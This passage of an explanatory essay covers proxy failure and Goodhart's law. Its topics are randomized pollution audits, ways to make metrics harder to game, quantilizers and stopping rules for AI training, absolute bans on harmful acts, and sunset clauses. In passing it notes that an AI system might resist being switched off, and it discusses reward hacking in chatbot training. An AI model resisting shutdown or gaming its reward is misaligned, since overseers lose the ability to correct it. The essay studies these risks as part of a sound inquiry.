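Auditors in the new system reported that readings met the limit 15 percentage points less often than auditors in the old system did, even though the plants became cleaner. A minister who judged the reform by the audit reports alone might have concluded that pollution had risen and cancelled it.

### Would it work for other audits?

The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor work if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and a plant could pay its auditor on the side if no one repeated the readings.

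Honest measurement must also have consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants at least once, so owners had reason to fear a truthful report. Another part of the experiment roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. According to a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In the preliminary results, their pollution did not fall significantly either.

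The companion report puts the extra cost of proper audits and repeat readings at about $580 per plant a year, and values the reduction in pollution at about $7,275. Both figures are tentative. The report warns that trying to save money by repeating very few readings and punishing false ones severely would make cheating easier, because a plant would have fewer checkers to bribe and more to gain from bribing each of them.

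Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Company accounts and credit ratings involve a similar conflict of interest, but pollution is unusually easy to check. The colleges could return to the same chimney, typically within a couple of weeks, and use the same method. Nobody can repeat a judgement about a bank's solvency or an AI model's safety as easily, which makes it harder to tell a dishonest auditor from a mistaken one. The experiment still suggests asking who chooses and pays the outside auditors in the voluntary White House accord, and whether anyone repeats their work.

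### Measures that are harder to game

An independent auditor can stop people from faking a number, but not from pursuing it at the expense of everything else. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reviews ways to make the measure itself harder to exploit, and the drawbacks of each.

One way to keep a policy tied to its goal is to use several measures. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, art counts for nothing. Even a rough measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason not to drop it. But adding tests in more subjects doesn't help if pupils are cheating, because they can cheat the same way on every test. Each new measure can also create new ways to game the system.

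Another safeguard is to keep the measure secret. People who understand the goal but don't know the measure may find it safest to pursue the goal. Over time, though, they tend to work out the measure by noticing who gets rewarded. Managers whose own results depend on the measure also have a reason to leak it. Replacing the measure regularly helps, as when examiners write new questions each year, but pupils can still learn what kinds of question to expect.

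Chance can protect a measure even if everyone knows how it works. Suppose a school can spend a term drilling pupils in one subject, which raises that subject's score by 10 points, or improving its teaching, which raises the scores in all five subjects by 4 points. If the school knows which subject the inspectors will test, drilling is worth 10 points and better teaching 4. If the inspectors draw the subject at random at the end of term, then:

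expected gain from drilling = 10 / 5 = 2

expected gain from better teaching = 4

Better teaching now brings twice the reward. But a good school may do badly through bad luck, and its teachers may think the system unfair. Anything outside the five subjects still doesn't count.

Manheim recommends that designers imagine how they could game a measure before they introduce it. An official in Hanoi who spent an afternoon doing this might have foreseen that people would farm rats for the bounty.

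A regulator can also stop attaching rewards to the measure and use it only to find problems. For example, a manager could use performance figures to decide who needs a mentor instead of who gets a bonus. This removes one of John and colleagues' two conditions for proxy failure, that the proxy has consequences for the agents. But the consequences are hard to keep out. Manheim describes a British phonics test that could identify young children at risk of reading problems but quickly became a way to judge their teachers.

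### Why a new proxy is still a proxy

If every proxy eventually fails, a regulator might replace each one before it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a version of this works. At each step, their proxy contains the feature that currently adds the most value per unit of resources and the feature that adds the least. The agent moves resources from the second to the first, while all other features stay fixed. If their Compactness condition holds, the world ends up in the best achievable state.

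Neth objects that this method requires knowledge that regulators lack, which is why they use a proxy in the first place. They would have to measure every feature, know how much each one currently adds to true value, and hold the rest constant. Using many proxies at once has the same weakness, because all of them may omit something nobody can measure. If the omitted feature matters as much as Neth's balance conditions require, pursuing the new proxies far enough will still do harm.

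Neth also considers a remedy from decision theory, having the agent follow the rules of consistent choice. One rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. An agent that obeys all the rules behaves as if it were maximising some measure of value, so nobody has to write the measure down. But the rules don't ensure that the measure is the right one, and a perfectly consistent AI system could still kill everyone. Getting the system to learn people's preferences instead is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

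He is more hopeful about what he calls "chill optimization", in which the regulator pursues the best proxy available, stops when things start to get worse, and then looks for a better one. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, a regulator who started from 3 of each and stopped at the first sign of decline would keep a total value of about 6.58 instead of ending with 4.25.

This requires knowing only whether life is getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell. Some damage takes years to appear. A decline may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster or a hostile neighbour, and the policy may be the only thing preventing a steeper one. In Vietnam, planners who saw a hamlet become less secure blamed the insurgents and bombed it again. Neth adds that institutions may have legal reasons to keep going, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

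### Pushing less hard

Many proxies do good until people pursue them too hard, so a regulator can limit how hard people pursue them. The simplest way is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. Manheim expects a salesperson with a fixed target to be less likely to steal colleagues' customers than one who earns more with every sale. But a standard can also backfire. After rules capped the hours of airline crews, he writes, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, and some crews may now work more than before.

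For AI systems, Maier and colleagues recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's size so that training can't go too far. They draw on mathematical results about the error in a proxy, which is the difference between the proxy and the goal. Choosing ever higher scores keeps improving results if extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes, but if extreme errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Developers can't write down the goal, so they can't tell which situation they are in or how large the margin should be.

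The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method in 2016 that does give a numerical limit. Her *quantilizer* starts from the actions that someone would ordinarily take, with their usual probabilities. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random. Keeping only the best tenth makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before, so:

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

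If an agent ordinarily chooses at random among 1,000 plans, one of which would kill 1,000 people and the others nobody, it causes one death on average. If a flaw in the proxy gives the fatal plan the highest score, an agent that maximises the proxy will choose it and kill 1,000 people. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent chooses at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores, so it has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the fatal one and causes 10 deaths on average. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues tested, limits the risk in a similar way, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before selection.

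The limit caps the harm, but a policy can still defeat its purpose, since ten expected deaths are nine more than before. The limit also offers little protection where ordinary behaviour is already terrible, as in an army whose units often kill civilians. It weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, an agent that quantilizes each choice separately could make it up to 1,000 times as likely.

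*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a rule for when to stop. The rule treats the proxy and the goal as directions, and it is safe only if the developer knows the largest possible angle between them. If this angle is 45 degrees, any step less than 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction is sure to bring the goal closer. The developer stops when the next step would turn further than that. In the happiness example, the rule stops the agent when another unit of happiness would require giving up more than one unit of beauty. Starting from 3 of each, that again gives a total of 6.58. In simulations the method avoided the decline, but it often gave up some of the possible gain because it is designed for the worst case.

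Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, limit how far a system may move from ordinary behaviour. Suppose that under ordinary behaviour the proxy and the goal have a correlation of r, and measure the gains in both in standard deviations. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × distance) / r

The distance measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed. With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.8 at a distance of 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. If the proxy gain rises to 1.2 but the distance rises to 2, the guaranteed true gain falls to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on this kind of distance in four realistic settings, including training a chatbot on human preferences. It prevented reward hacking better than the penalty developers usually apply. But estimating r requires measuring the goal at least occasionally,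 and a correlation measured in ordinary times may be a poor guide to very rare disasters.

### Acts that no goal can justify

A government can also prohibit certain acts, whatever their purpose. Under the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, for instance, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, not even war. Floyd's conditions for securitization require a speaker to forecast that the good will exceed the harm, but a fixed prohibition applies whatever the forecast.

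The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends such rules in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues that people have evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that their own power would benefit everyone, so anyone who concludes that a harmful act is necessary for the common good should suspect their own reasoning. He limits this to humans, and would not give the same rule to a society of AI systems whose estimates were reliable.

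Suppose officials consider a harmful act on 1,000 occasions, and it would really do more good than harm on 10 of them. They recognise 9 of the 10, but also see a justification in 5 per cent of the other 990 cases, or about 50. Then:

chance that an act which seems justified really is = 9 / (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

A ban prevents about 50 mistaken acts, but it also prevents the 9 good ones. It is worth having unless the average good act does more than about five and a half times as much good as the average mistaken act does harm.

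Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply that this is itself an argument about results. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to obey a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. If one of the 9 acts would save a city, the ban could be a disaster. A consequentialist might prefer requiring a second opinion to banning the acts. If an independent reviewer with the same error rates must also approve each act, about 8 justified acts and 2 or 3 unjustified ones get through, and the chance that an approved act is justified rises to about 77 per cent.

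The reviewer's independence therefore matters a great deal. Officials in the same department often share fears, intelligence reports and a minister, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. High stakes don't show that a harmful act is necessary, because people who are wrong about the need for it may also think they are saving a city. The case for an absolute ban is strongest where independent review is least likely, as in a secret programme during an emergency.

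A ban can fail because people redefine what it covers. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the advice in 2004. A ban also needs someone to enforce it. Murder was already illegal in Colombia, but the army's killings declined only after the press exposed them.

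### Deciding in advance when to stop

A policy's supporters can defend it after almost any result. They can say that the policy is working if violence falls, or that the country needs more of it if violence rises. Agreeing beforehand on what would count as failure makes this harder.

Medical researchers already do this. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them more often were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already reduced, so the treatment had succeeded by that proxy. A monitoring board, separate from the doctors treating the patients, tracked deaths and had agreed in advance how much harm would be too much. On its recommendation, the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs in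 1989. 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Most public policies have no placebo group, but a government can decide in advance what outcome it wants, when to check for it, and who else will measure it. Hanoi could have asked a doctor to set the same number of rat traps in the same sewers each month, and promised to end the bounty if the catch had not fallen after three months. Anthropic's old pledge to pause set its conditions in advance but did not name an outside judge.

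An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, changes what happens if nobody acts. Without one, opponents of a law need enough votes to repeal it. With one, its supporters need enough votes to keep it. In practice, they often find them:

- **Britain.** After bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people in 1974, Parliament passed emergency powers against terrorism that would expire after six months. It kept renewing or replacing them until 2000, when it passed a permanent law.
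- **The PATRIOT Act.** Congress gave 16 of the act's surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020. The provision for searches without immediate notice never had an expiry date.
- **American national emergencies.** Under a 1976 law, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later.

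Emergency powers do sometimes lapse. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had expired by the end of March 2022. One likely reason for the difference is that most voters had felt the restrictions and could see the emergency receding, whereas few people notice a surveillance power, and a legislator who lets one expire may be blamed for the next attack. These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so we can't infer from them how often emergency powers lapse in general.

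A law can lapse without anyone having found it harmful or useless. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. The ban expired in September 2004, although an evaluation for the Justice Department that year had found it too early to judge the effect on gun crime. An expiry date can force legislators to make a decision, but they can base it on evidence only if someone starts collecting data when the law takes effect and the date leaves enough time for the effects to appear.
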